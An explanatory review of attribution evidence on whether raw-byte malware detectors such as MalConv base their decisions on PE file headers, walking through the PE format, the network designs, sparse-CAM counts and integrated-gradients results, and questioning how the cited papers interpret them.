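# Do raw-byte malware detectors rely on file headers? The attribution evidence

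## Windows executables and the networks that read their raw bytes

A static malware detector classifies a program as malicious or benign by examining its file without running it. For years, these detectors relied on features chosen by experts, such as the system functions a program imports or the sizes of its parts. Since 2017, researchers have also trained neural networks that take the file's byte sequence as input. These raw-byte models learn during training which byte patterns to base the classification on.

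Networks that read raw bytes don't need a parser, which is useful because malware authors break the rules of the file format, sometimes on purpose, and software that parses malicious files needs constant upkeep. But these networks learn their own patterns, so nobody knows in advance what the patterns are. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) traced the decisions of the best-known raw-byte model in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* and found that it gave more weight to the file headers than to the code. This is odd because headers make up a tiny share of most programs and the malicious instructions are elsewhere. How much to conclude from this finding depends on details of the file format and the network.

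### From byte 0 to the overlay

Windows .exe and .dll files use the Portable Executable (PE) format, which Microsoft (2017) specifies. A PE file starts with headers, followed by sections that hold the program's code, data and resources such as icons.

The first 64 bytes are the DOS header, a leftover from MS-DOS, the operating system that came before Windows. Windows uses only six of them. The first two must be the letters MZ, and the last four, at offset 60 (0x3C in hexadecimal), point to the start of the real header. The other 58 bytes can hold any values, and Matt Pietrek dismisses them as unimportant in a 2002 article for MSDN Magazine.

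The stub comes next. It is a tiny MS-DOS program that prints "This program cannot be run in DOS mode", and Windows never runs it. The header and stub together usually take 128 bytes, according to the OSDev Wiki, a reference site for operating system developers, though a program's developer can substitute a different stub.

Between the stub and the real header, Microsoft's linker (the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program) adds a block called the Rich header, named for the word "Rich" near its end. It records which compiler and linker versions produced the pieces. Most other linkers don't add it, Microsoft's chapter on headers omits it, and Windows ignores it. In files from Microsoft's linker, the pointer at offset 60 often holds the value 232, which leaves room for the block by placing the real header about a hundred bytes past the end of the usual stub.

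The pointer leads to a four-byte signature, the letters PE followed by two zero bytes. Next is the 20-byte COFF header, named after the older Common Object File Format, from which Microsoft derived the PE format. It contains the processor type, the number of sections, the time the file was created and some flags. The optional header follows. Despite its name, every program must have one, and it is normally 224 bytes long in a 32-bit program and 240 in a 64-bit one. Windows reads it to find the address where execution starts, the preferred location in memory and a directory of important tables, including the list of functions that the program imports from other files. Some fields matter much less. The linker's version number only records how the file was made, and Windows verifies the checksum only for drivers and certain libraries, so an ordinary program runs normally with a wrong one.

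The section table is the last part of the headers. Each entry takes 40 bytes and gives a section's name, its position and size in the file, its address and size in memory, and flags that mark it, for example, as executable. Windows ignores the names. Pietrek writes that a section called FOOBAR is as valid as one called .text, the usual name for the code section.

For a 64-bit program with five sections and a pointer value of 232, the sizes add up like this:

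| Bytes | Part | Use to Windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | DOS header | "MZ" and the pointer only |
| 64–127 | DOS stub | none |
| 128–231 | Rich header and padding | none |
| 232–255 | PE signature and COFF header | needed for loading |
| 256–495 | Optional header | mostly needed for loading |
| 496–695 | Section table | needed, except the names |
| 696–1,023 | Filler | none |
| 1,024 onwards | Sections | loaded into memory |
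| After the last section | Overlay | not loaded as part of the program |

The filler is there because every section must start at a multiple of the file alignment, which is 512 bytes by default. The same rule produces slack bytes after sections, since their content rarely ends on such a boundary. In Pietrek's example, KERNEL32.DLL from Windows XP, the code section begins at byte 1,024 and contains 476,760 bytes but occupies 477,184, which leaves 424 slack bytes before the data section.

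The overlay is whatever comes after the last section. It can hold debugging information, and it can also hold a signed program's certificates, which Windows may consult but does not load with the rest of the file. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) notes that the format does not forbid appending more bytes. Together, the DOS header, the stub, the slack and the overlay give a PE file a good deal of space whose content does not affect what the program does. A raw-byte model receives all of it in the same form as the code.

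### MalConv

Demetrio and colleagues traced the decisions of MalConv, a network that Raff, Barker and colleagues presented in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017). Only the DOS header has a fixed place in a Windows executable. Its pointer gives the location of the PE headers (the COFF header, optional header and section table), and the sections can come in almost any order. Raff and colleagues therefore designed MalConv to recognise a telling pattern wherever it appears in the file.

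The input is a sequence of values from 0 to 256. Values 0 to 255 are the possible bytes, and 256 is padding that fills up files shorter than the input limit. MalConv first replaces each value with its embedding, a list of eight numbers that the network learns during training. Raff and colleagues avoided the plain byte values because these would make byte 65 "close" to byte 66, which means nothing in a program file, where the same byte can be part of an instruction, a letter or a pixel of an icon.

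The network then cuts the sequence into windows of 500 bytes that do not overlap. With eight numbers for each byte, a window amounts to 4,000 numbers. A filter is a set of learned weights that turns those 4,000 numbers into a single one, large when the window resembles the pattern the filter has learned. MalConv has 128 filters, and each is gated, meaning that a second set of weights computes a factor between 0 and 1 by which the network multiplies the first result. Leaving aside the activation function on the first part, filter $k$ applied to window $t$ gives

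$$h_k(t) = (w_k \cdot z_t + b_k)\;\sigma(v_k \cdot z_t + c_k)$$

where $z_t$ stands for the 4,000 numbers of the window, $w_k$ and $v_k$ are the two sets of weights, $b_k$ and $c_k$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1.

Global max pooling then keeps only each filter's largest value over all windows, $m_k = \max_t h_k(t)$, and discards the other values and the largest value's position. Raff and colleagues also tried averaging and got worse results. They argue that a revealing feature may occur once in a file of two million bytes, and averaging would dilute it. Pooling reduces the file to 128 numbers, which fully connected layers turn into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more means malware.

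The original MalConv accepts up to 2 MB and cuts off the rest of a longer file. Demetrio and colleagues examined a version from *EMBER*, in which Anderson and Roth (2018) trained the network on their own collection of files. This version accepts 1 MB, which is 1,048,576 bytes, or 2,097 full windows. Headers that fit in the first 1,500 bytes fill three of those windows, so they would get about 0.14% of the importance if it were spread evenly over the input.

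Max pooling makes an even spread impossible, though. For each of the 128 filters, it keeps only the value from the highest-scoring window, so at most 128 windows can supply values to the final layers. When a file fills the whole 1 MB, max pooling discards the values from at least 94% of the windows because other windows scored higher on every filter.

A single window can cover several parts of the file. In the example in the table above, the first window (bytes 0 to 499) covers the DOS header, the stub, the Rich header, the COFF header, the whole optional header and the first four bytes of the section table. A filter that responds strongly to this window may be responding to any of these, or to a combination. The third window (bytes 1,000 to 1,499) covers 24 bytes of filler followed by 476 bytes of the first section. Separating the DOS header from the PE headers, or the end of the headers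 from the start of the code, therefore requires a method that works byte by byte, not just a record of which windows the pooling selects.

MalConv's ability to find a pattern wherever it appears is limited because its windows begin at multiples of 500 bytes, while sections begin at multiples of 512. The same stretch of code can therefore start at any position inside a window or straddle two windows, and these are different inputs to a filter with separate weights for all 500 positions. The DOS header, however, always occupies the same 64 positions of the first window.

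Raff and colleagues report 134,632 trainable parameters in the original description of MalConv, which is too few for the network they describe. Its 128 filters over windows of 4,000 numbers need 512,000 weights, and the gates double that number. Anderson and Roth report about a million parameters for their copy, which agrees with the arithmetic. "MalConv" refers to a family of reimplementations with different input limits and training files, so a result about one copy may not hold for another.

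### The FireEye network

A second architecture helps check whether the findings are specific to MalConv. Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, studied a deeper network at the security company FireEye. It uses the same 257 symbols but reads only the first 100 KB of a file and embeds each byte as ten numbers. Each of its 96 first-layer filters covers 11 bytes and moves one byte at a time, which gives 102,390 overlapping positions, where MalConv would have about 200 windows over the same input. Five rounds of convolution and pooling then combine these short patterns into larger ones, and a fully connected layer with a sigmoid function produces the classification.

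An 11-byte filter can respond to a single header field or part of a function name without covering the surrounding bytes. This network's input is also shorter, so the first 1,500 bytes make up about 1.5% of its 100 KB, ten times their share of MalConv's 1 MB. If a larger share of this network's attribution falls on the header, the shorter input may explain part of the difference.

Perasso and colleagues call the same design BBDNN. They used a version trained on Anderson and Roth's files, whereas Coull and Gardner trained theirs on millions of files from FireEye's sources, so the two studies share an architecture but not a trained model.

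### The training files

What a network learns from headers depends on how the headers of its benign and malicious training files differ, which depends on where the files came from. Raff and colleagues, for example, had two collections. Group A was put together in the way common in academic work, with benign files from a clean installation of Windows and popular applications such as Firefox, and malware from VirusShare, a public archive. Group B came from an antivirus company that meant it to resemble what real machines contain.

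Models trained on files like those in Group A did badly on Group B because they had learned to recognise Microsoft files rather than benign ones. Models trained on Group B did generalise to Group A. Raff and colleagues therefore trained MalConv only on Group B, first with 400,000 files split evenly between malicious and benign, and later with about two million from the same company. They tested it on both collections, using 43,967 malicious and 21,854 benign files for Group A. They considered the Group A test more informative because its files shared fewer incidental features of the collection process with the training set.

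The public copy of MalConv was trained on different data, the EMBER dataset of Anderson and Roth, which covers 1.1 million PE files. Of these, 900,000 are for training, a third of them unlabeled, and 200,000 are for testing, taken from the last two months of 2017. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs many commercial scanners on a file. Anderson and Roth labeled a file benign if no scanner flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did. They call the dataset relatively easy because this rule leaves out files on which the scanners disagreed.

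For legal reasons, they released extracted features and file fingerprints instead of the programs, but they trained MalConv on the programs themselves for ten days. At a false-positive rate below 0.1%, it caught 92.2% of the malware, slightly less than a decision-tree model that used the extracted features and default settings.

EMBER remains a standard dataset. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) uses an edition with one million files, and *EMBER2024* (2025) is a newer dataset under the EMBER name.

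### What "relying on the headers" can mean

The claim that a network relies on file headers can mean at least three things, and researchers have tested all of them on raw-byte models without always saying which one they meant.

Saying that a detector relies on the header can mean that attribution scores concentrate there. An attribution method scores each input byte for its contribution to the model's output, and researchers then add up the scores for each region of the file. Demetrio and colleagues based their header finding on such scores. If the method is sound, attribution describes the decision the network actually made on a particular file.

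Reliance can also mean that changing the region changes the output. To test this, the researcher overwrites the bytes and runs the network again. The result may disagree with attribution for two reasons, both due to max pooling. If a header window supplies the largest value for some filter and a code window supplies one almost as large, erasing the header hardly changes the score, because the filter then uses the code window's value. Conversely, a region that currently supplies no filter's largest value can start to supply several once someone fills it with suitable bytes. The choice of replacement bytes therefore matters. Neutral filler tests whether the network was using the region, whereas bytes that an attacker has optimised test whether the region can be made to change the output, which might be true of almost any region.

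Relying on headers can also mean that the headers alone are enough to classify a file. Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas (2017), in *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, trained networks on only 328 bytes of each file, the 64-byte DOS header and the 264 bytes starting at the PE signature. In the later comparison with MalConv, such a network reached 90.8% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) on the Group A test files, above MalConv's 88.1%. On Group B it reached 83.7%, below MalConv's 89.6%. The headers evidently carry a lot of information about the label. But these were separate networks with no other input, so their success shows what MalConv could have learned from the headers, not what it did learn. Feeding only the headers to an already trained MalConv would test that more directly.

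Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained MalConv on a new collection of 184,103 PE files. An attack that rewrites the DOS header got only 0.1% of the malware past the network. This result does not show whether an attribution method would also give the DOS header a low score, or whether the headers alone would be enough to classify these files.

How well a model does with one region alone also depends on how easy the files are to tell apart. On Canale's collection, a model given only the count of each byte value, without positions, ranked a random malicious file above a random benign one 99% of the time. When so little information is enough, a model's success with one region is better evidence about the collection than about the network.

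## Where MalConv's strongest activations fall in a file

MalConv's designers, Raff and colleagues, produced the first attribution results for it. They adapted the class activation map, which Zhou and colleagues had published in 2016 for image-classification networks. The adapted version, the sparse-CAM, traces every value that survives max pooling back to the window that produced it. Raff and colleagues then counted how many of these windows lay in each part of the file.

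### From pooled values back to windows

A class activation map divides a network's score for a class among the positions of the input. Zhou and colleagues worked with networks that average each filter's output over all positions, so every position gets a share of the score. In MalConv, only the window with a filter's largest value contributes through that filter. This makes the map sparse, which Raff and colleagues considered essential because nobody could examine a map that covers two million bytes.

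To build the map, one runs the network on a file and notes, for each filter $k$, the window with the largest value, $t_k^* = \arg\max_t h_k(t)$. If the pooled values fed directly into the output, the score for class $c$ (malicious or benign) would be, up to a constant,

$$s_c = \sum_{k=1}^{128} u_{c,k}\, h_k(t_k^*)$$

where $u_{c,k}$ is the weight that connects filter $k$ to class $c$. Each term in the sum belongs to one filter and one window, and its sign shows whether the window counts for the class. Suppose a filter outputs 0.2 on most of the code and 0.9 on the first window of the file. Pooling keeps the 0.9, and if the filter's weight for "malicious" is positive, the first window gets a malicious mark.

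MalConv has another layer between the pooled values and the output, so a filter's effect on the score can differ from file to file. Raff and colleagues report only that the sign of the map decides whether a mark is malicious or benign.

Each filter has one winner, so a file has at most 128 marked windows. It usually has fewer, because several filters can have the same winner. Finally, Raff and colleagues used pefile, a library that parses PE files, to look up which part of the file each marked window lies in.

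### The count over 224 files

Raff and colleagues applied the method to 224 files chosen at random from the Group A test set, which came from different sources than the training data. They report the counts below, and the percentages and the remainder are calculated from those counts.

| Part of the file | Malicious marks | Share | Benign marks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 15,871 | 60.5% | 11,183 | 58.0% |
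| .rsrc (resources) | 3,315 | 12.6% | 2,653 | 13.8% |
| .text (code) | 2,878 | 11.0% | 2,414 | 12.5% |
| UPX1 (packed content) | 697 | 2.7% | 596 | 3.1% |
| .data | 669 | 2.6% | 423 | 2.2% |
| CODE (code) | 615 | 2.3% | 505 | 2.6% |
| .rdata (read-only data) | 383 | 1.5% | 243 | 1.3% |
| .reloc (relocations) | 214 | 0.8% | 77 | 0.4% |
| Remainder | 1,590 | 6.1% | 1,196 | 6.2% |
| Total | 26,232 | | 19,290 | |

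Each mark must represent a filter, not a distinct window. The malicious marks alone average 71 per file in the headers, and if each were a separate window, the headers would be about 35,000 bytes long. Headers of ordinary size touch about three windows, so each of those windows produced the strongest activation for about 24 filters on average.

The two rows of marks add up to 45,522, but 128 filters and 224 files give only 28,672 winners, so some winners must appear more than once. The most likely reason is that Raff and colleagues made a separate map for each class, and a filter can have a positive weight in both. In that case, at least 16,850 winners, or 59%, count as both malicious and benign evidence. This would help explain why the two columns of percentages are so similar. It also means that the columns are not separate bodies of evidence for each verdict.

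Either way, the marks are heavily concentrated in the headers. Raff and colleagues don't give the sizes of the 224 files, but *Echelon* (Raju and Wang, 2021) assembled a comparable collection, with malware from VirusShare and benign files from fresh Windows installations. Its files average 0.33 MB, or about 660 windows. Three header windows make up less than 0.5% of a file that size, but on Raff and colleagues' count they would hold about 60% of the marks, more than a hundred times an even share. *Echelon* left out files over 1 MB, so the average file size in Group A may well be larger and the imbalance greater.

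Raff and colleagues expected any method to learn a good deal from the headers, which they call the most structured and accessible part of a program. Another of their experiments may explain why the rest of the file contains so few of the strongest activations for its size. They trained networks on random chunks of 500 to 10,000 bytes, giving each chunk its file's label. These networks reached accuracies of up to 95% but often fell to between 65% and 80% on new data. Raff and colleagues concluded that most of a program may be standard code shared by malicious and benign software, which a network trained on chunks can only memorise.

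Some of MalConv's marks fall in code. Different compilers name the code section .text or CODE, and these sections together hold 13% of the malicious marks and 15% of the benign ones. The resource section holds almost as many. It stores icons and similar material but can also contain executable code, so a mark there doesn't show which kind of content the filter responded to.

### The marks in packed files

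Raff and colleagues single out UPX1, the section where the packing program UPX stores a program's compressed contents. Malware authors often pack their programs to hinder analysis, but many legitimate developers also pack theirs, and Raff and colleagues warn that many models learn to treat packed programs as malicious. Because UPX1 had similar numbers of malicious and benign marks, they suggest that MalConv may have avoided this mistake.

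The counts only weakly support that. Malware can also contain benign marks, and the table does not separate marks in malware from marks in benign programs. Two thirds of the Group A test files are malware, so most of the benign marks in UPX1 could come from packed malware. Possible double counting makes the balance between 697 and 596 even less informative. Finding out whether MalConv treats packing as malicious would require comparing its scores for packed and unpacked benign files.

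Raju and Wang did separate malicious from benign files. They traced MalConv's strongest activations back to sections in the same way, then divided each section's average number of these activations per malicious file by its average per benign file. The ratio was far from 1 for several sections, including UPX1 and CODE. But the averages include files that lack the section, so a section that is more common in one class gets a skewed ratio even if the filters respond to it identically in both. Raju and Wang also computed the ratios only on training files that MalConv had classified as benign, so the only malware included was malware it had missed.

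### Why 60% looked like an improvement

Raff and colleagues presented it as an improvement that "only" 58–61% of the information MalConv used came from the header. They were comparing MalConv with byte n-gram models, previously the main way to classify programs without parsing them. A byte n-gram is a run of n consecutive bytes, and these models classify a file by which n-grams from a long list occur anywhere in it. Raff and colleagues report that n-gram models trained on the same data got almost all their information from the header, and they count this narrow focus among the weaknesses that MalConv overcomes.

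The accuracy figures fit this view. When the training set grew from 400,000 files to two million, MalConv's balanced accuracy on Group A rose from 88.1% to 94.0%, while the n-gram model's fell from 87.0% to 82.6%. The paper attributes the fall to brittleness, since an n-gram feature no longer matches if any one of its bytes changes.

There is less evidence about where n-gram models get their information than the comparison implies. It comes from *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification* (2016), in which Raff, Zak and colleagues trained a linear model on the 200,000 six-byte runs that occurred in the most files, using a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The few runs that kept nonzero weights under the strongest penalty on Group B included pieces of "KERNEL32.DLL", the name of a Windows library, and of function names beginning with "GetProc".

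They then joined overlapping or adjacent runs to see what larger patterns the model was using. About 17% of the joined patterns were text, and 43% were very simple sequences, mostly alternating stretches of the byte values 0 and 255. They couldn't identify the remaining 40%. From this they "suspect" that n-gram models get most of the information that carries over to new files from the PE header and plain text. Names of imported functions, however, normally sit in one of the sections, and the headers only point to the table that lists them. The study also did not count what fraction of the runs lay in the headers, so there is no n-gram figure to compare with MalConv's 58–61%.

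Three of the same researchers later tested n-grams on separate parts of the file. Zak, Raff and Nicholas, in *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?*, trained one model on each of four regions, again using Group B for training:

| Region | Accuracy on Group A | Accuracy on Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | 76.4% | 87.7% |
| Imports | 83.8% | 88.7% |
| Executable sections | 80.5% | 88.1% |
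| Other data | 69.6% | 84.4% |
| Whole file | 87.0% | 92.5% |

N-grams can evidently learn from code, and by these figures the code model was slightly more accurate than the header model. But when Zak and colleagues combined the four models' predictions, the best combination reached 83.6% on Group A, no better than the imports model alone. If the code model had learned something different from the others, combining them should have improved accuracy. Zak and colleagues infer that n-grams in the code section mostly pick up the same information as the imports and headers, perhaps because programs that import certain functions also reuse certain stretches of code.

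This complicates Raff and colleagues' reading of MalConv's marks in .text as a sign that the network draws on a wider range of information. A window of code can produce a filter's highest activation because its bytes tend to accompany a particular compiler or library, which the headers and imports also reveal. MalConv's windows are much longer than six bytes and may capture more of what the code does, but a window's location can't show whether they do.

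### What a count of winners misses

The percentages in Raff and colleagues' table are shares of marks, not of the score. A filter's contribution to the score depends on its pooled value and on how strongly the later layers respond to it, and the count includes neither. Sixty header winners that each change the score by 0.01 would outnumber five code winners that each change it by 0.5, but the code would contribute about four times as much. Adding up the contributions, which the method has to compute anyway to find their signs, would have given a better measure.

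The count also leaves out every window that came second, so the headers may have won most filters only narrowly. A plot in *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024) is evidence against this, at least for the malware samples it covers. It shows MalConv's average gated activation along the file before pooling, so it includes the losing windows. The activation is roughly even across the file except in the headers at the start, where it is noticeably higher. An average over filters can still hide individual filters for which a code window comes close, and a high activation may count toward either the malicious or the benign class.

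The paper also reports that activation in the header region rose after the researchers inserted adversarial bytes into the .text section. This observation calls for caution because a window's activation in MalConv depends only on the 500 bytes in that window, so new bytes in .text can't directly raise activation in the header region. Either the insertion also changed the headers, or the difference comes from how the researchers scaled the plot or chose the samples.

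Raju and Wang trained a second network to catch malware that MalConv had missed, using only the sections with lopsided ratios. One version received those sections whole. Another received only the 500-byte blocks that had won a filter in MalConv, which cut the data by about 94%. The two-stage system detected 92.5% of the malware with whole sections and 92.9% with the winning blocks, at false-positive rates of about 0.1%, so discarding the losing blocks did not reduce detection in this setting. When Raju and Wang also told the second network which section each winning block came from, detection rose to 94.0%. This suggests that a winning block's location is useful for detection, but max pooling removes that information before MalConv's final layers.

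The count is ambiguous when a window straddles the end of the headers. If the headers end at byte 1,024, the third window starts inside them but lies almost wholly in the first section. A rule based on a window's first byte would count it as header, while a rule based on the majority of its bytes would count it as code. Raff and colleagues don't state their rule, and because only about three windows are involved, the choice could reassign a good part of the 60%. Windows of 512 bytes would avoid the problem in files with the default alignment, because every section would start at a window boundary. Raju and Wang tried several widths for their system and got the best results with 256 bytes on one collection and 512 on the other.

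No rule can show which bytes within a window a filter responded to. For example, a filter that responds to the stub's message about DOS mode and one that responds to the address of the import table would usually both mark the first window, although Windows ignores the message and needs the address to load the program.

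## Integrated gradients applied to MalConv

Demetrio and colleagues attributed MalConv's output to single bytes, rather than whole windows, using integrated gradients, a general attribution method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). They preferred it to the alternatives because it needs less computation and doesn't require training a second model to explain the first.

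### Adding up gradients along a path

The gradient of a network's output with respect to one input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. The gradient can be zero even for an important input, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason that the output is 1. Similarly, when a detector's score for a file is already near 0 or 1, small changes to the input may not move it.

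Integrated gradients starts instead from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real input, adding up the gradients on the way. For input number $i$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z) = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $z$ is the real input, $z'$ the baseline and $\alpha$ the fraction of the way travelled. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance that this number has moved.

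An example is $f = z_1 z_2$ at $z_1 = 0.8$ and $z_2 = 0.5$, with a baseline of zero for both. At fraction $\alpha$ of the path from baseline to input, the values are $0.8\alpha$ and $0.5\alpha$. The gradient with respect to $z_1$ is the current value of $z_2$, which averages 0.25 over the path. Multiplying that by the change in $z_1$, 0.8, gives an attribution of 0.2. For $z_2$, the average gradient is 0.4 and the change is 0.5, which also gives 0.2. The two attributions add up to 0.4, the value of $f$ at the input.

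The attributions from integrated gradients always sum to $f(z) - f(z')$, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It implies one half of what they call sensitivity. This half requires that if the input and baseline differ in a single number and the outputs differ, that number gets a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient violates this requirement in the flat example above. The other half requires a zero attribution for any number on which the function does not depend. Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their layers compute it differently.

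Every path from the baseline to the input gives a method with these properties. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line also guarantees equal attributions to two features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values. This is a good argument for the straight line, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of permitted methods in advance, so integrated gradients still rests on assumptions.

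One of those assumptions matters for MalConv. Suppose the output is the larger of two numbers, 0.9 and 0.8, and both are zero in the baseline. The first number stays larger along the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole 0.9 and assigns the other nothing. The Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which averages over the orders in which the numbers can be switched on, assigns them 0.5 and 0.4. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, with the smaller of two numbers, and call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective.

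Max pooling is a function of this kind. If a code window's activation stays just below a header window's along the whole path, the code window gets no credit through that filter, as in the count of winners. If its activation is the highest for part of the path, integrated gradients credits it for that part, even if another window's activation is higher in the complete file. Integrated gradients therefore only partly corrects the sparse-CAM's winner-takes-all behavior.

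In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z) \approx (z_i - z'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_i}$$

With 20 steps, the product example gives 0.21 for each input and a total of 0.42, which is 5% too high. With 50 steps, the total is 0.408, which is 2% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation network. They advise comparing the total with $f(z) - f(z')$ and adding steps if the two differ. Demetrio and colleagues repeat the range of 20 to 300 but report neither their own number of steps nor the result of this check. The result would have been useful because MalConv's gradient jumps whenever a different window produces the largest output for some filter,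 and a sum with too few steps can miss such jumps.

### Eight numbers for every byte

Bytes are categories, and MalConv looks up each one's embedding in a table. No values lie between byte 65 and byte 66, so integrated gradients has no path to follow, and there is no gradient with respect to the byte's value. Demetrio and colleagues therefore apply the method to the eight numbers of the embedding. This produces eight attributions for each byte, which they average into one signed number. A positive number counts toward a malware verdict and a negative one toward a benign verdict.

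Averaging over the eight embedding numbers makes the attributions of a whole file add up to an eighth of the difference in output. Summing them, as Coull and Gardner did for the FireEye network, preserves the full difference. The relative weight of two bytes or two regions is the same either way. Both methods give zero attribution to a byte whose embedding numbers contribute +0.3 and −0.3, even though the network responded to it.

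Intermediate points on the path are less like real inputs for MalConv than they are for images. Halfway along, every byte's embedding is midway between the baseline's embedding and its own, and no actual file produces such embeddings. The same problem arises in language models. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) explains that points on a straight line between word embeddings are not representative of text, which is why the variant in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) bends the path. MalConv's attributions likewise depend on gradients at points where the network was never directly trained.

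### An empty file as the baseline

Demetrio and colleagues required a baseline that gets a null response from the network and has very low entropy, meaning nearly uniform content. Without the second condition, the baseline could be an adversarial input that gets a null response through some quirk of the network. Two candidates have uniform content: a file of zero bytes, and an empty file, which MalConv receives as a sequence of only the padding symbol 256. They chose the empty file because MalConv gives it a null response but rates the file of zero bytes 20% likely to be malware.

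By completeness, the choice of baseline determines the sum of the byte contributions. Suppose a malicious file scores 0.95. If the baseline is the empty file, the contributions of the malicious file's bytes sum to essentially 0.95 (before the averaging). If the baseline is a file of zero-valued bytes, they would sum to 0.75, because the remaining 0.2 is the baseline's own score and isn't attributed to any byte.

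The choice of baseline also determines which bytes can get a nonzero score. The formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so any input equal to the baseline gets zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model in which the baseline for blood sugar is 0. A patient whose blood sugar is 0 would get no attribution for it, although that value would be fatal. Headers contain many zero bytes, and some are informative, such as a checksum field that nobody filled in. A zero-byte baseline would give them all a score of zero. The empty-file baseline uses the value 256, which no real byte has, so every byte of the program can get a score and only the padding after its end cannot.

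The empty file is clearly the better candidate on both counts. It is less clear that it represents an absence of information. In an image classifier with a thousand classes, a score near 0 for "fireboat" means only that the network detected no fireboat, but a malware detector has two classes, so a score near 0 is a confident classification as benign. The attributions therefore explain why a file looks less benign than an empty one. For a benign program that also scores near 0, the contributions must sum to almost 0, however large they are individually.

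Nor does padding have to be meaningless to the network. Work on language models gives reasons for doubt:

- *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) warns that the padding embedding may happen to lie close to some words and far from others, which distorts the attributions.
- *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a language model's output on baselines made of padding and got 0.69 to 1.12 for sequences of 25 to 100 tokens, where a baseline of mask tokens (which stand in for hidden words during training) gave 0.05 to 0.08.
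- According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models that predict text word by word never learn to read padding as missing information.

MalConv has one advantage over these models, which is that it was trained on whole windows of padding, after the end of every file shorter than 1 MB. But training never put padding at byte 0, where a real file has the letters MZ. Padding also reveals that a file is short. If benign and malicious training files differed in length, MalConv could have learned to treat padding as evidence, and a null response is compatible with padding being evidence for "benign". The check by Demetrio and colleagues rules out only a baseline that already looks malicious.

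### One header map and one set of totals

One of the analysis's two figures maps the opening bytes of a malware sample, with each byte coloured red or blue according to the sign of its attribution. Both colours appear throughout the DOS header, not only on the six bytes that Windows uses. Demetrio and colleagues had expected no attribution in this header. In his doctoral thesis, *Formalizing evasion attacks against machine learning security detectors* (2020), Demetrio reprints the map, describes the file as "a sample program", and calls the contributions in the DOS header false.

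Integrated gradients provides finer evidence than the sparse-CAM because it gives each byte within a window its own attribution. The map shows that bytes in the DOS header contributed to this file's score, measured relative to an empty file.

For the other figure, Demetrio and colleagues added up the contributions of all the bytes in each part of the file, then scaled the totals so that their absolute values sum to 100%. The code section, .text, has a large share, but the COFF and optional headers have a larger share than the other parts. Those two headers normally take up 244 bytes in a 32-bit program, while a code section can take up hundreds of thousands, so the headers contribute far more per byte. This fits what Kolosnjaji and colleagues noticed in 2018 while attacking MalConv, that the network gives more weight to the beginning of a file.

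The totals are sums of signed numbers, so red and blue bytes in the same region offset each other. A code section with many strong contributions in both directions can therefore have a small total. The figure compares the net contribution of each region rather than how much the network's output depends on it.

The header map comes from a single file. The totals may well come from one file too, since the paper doesn't say how many were used and its discussion refers to "the program" and "the input program" in the singular. The paper reports no measure of spread, and the experiment as described covers only malware. We therefore don't know how the same regions score in benign programs, which is a serious gap when the claim is about how MalConv tells the two apart. Raff and colleagues' count also favoured the headers, and it adds support because it covered 224 files and a different copy of MalConv,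 though both methods pass through the same max pooling.

### Two accounts of the code section

The paper describes its own result in several ways, and they don't agree. In the abstract, Demetrio and colleagues write that MalConv learned nothing "meaningful" for detecting malware from the data and text sections. When they discuss the totals, they write that .text "has a large impact on the classification" and explain this by saying that the malicious content probably lies there. The claims line up like this:

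| Place in the paper | Claim | Support from the two figures |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Nothing meaningful learned from data and text sections | None |
| Introduction | Decisions rest mostly on the header, "almost ignoring" data and text | Contradicted for .text |
| Discussion of the totals | .text matters a lot, the COFF and optional headers more | Yes, for an unstated number of files |
| Conclusion | Nonzero weight on header bytes known to be useless | Yes, for one malware sample |

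A regional total doesn't show which patterns the network responded to, so it can't support the claim that those patterns were meaningless. MalConv might give .text a lot of weight and still respond only to superficial patterns there, such as the habits of a particular compiler. Zak and colleagues' experiments with n-grams make this fairly plausible, and the abstract could then be defended by stressing the word "meaningful". But Demetrio and colleagues lean toward the opposite view in their discussion.

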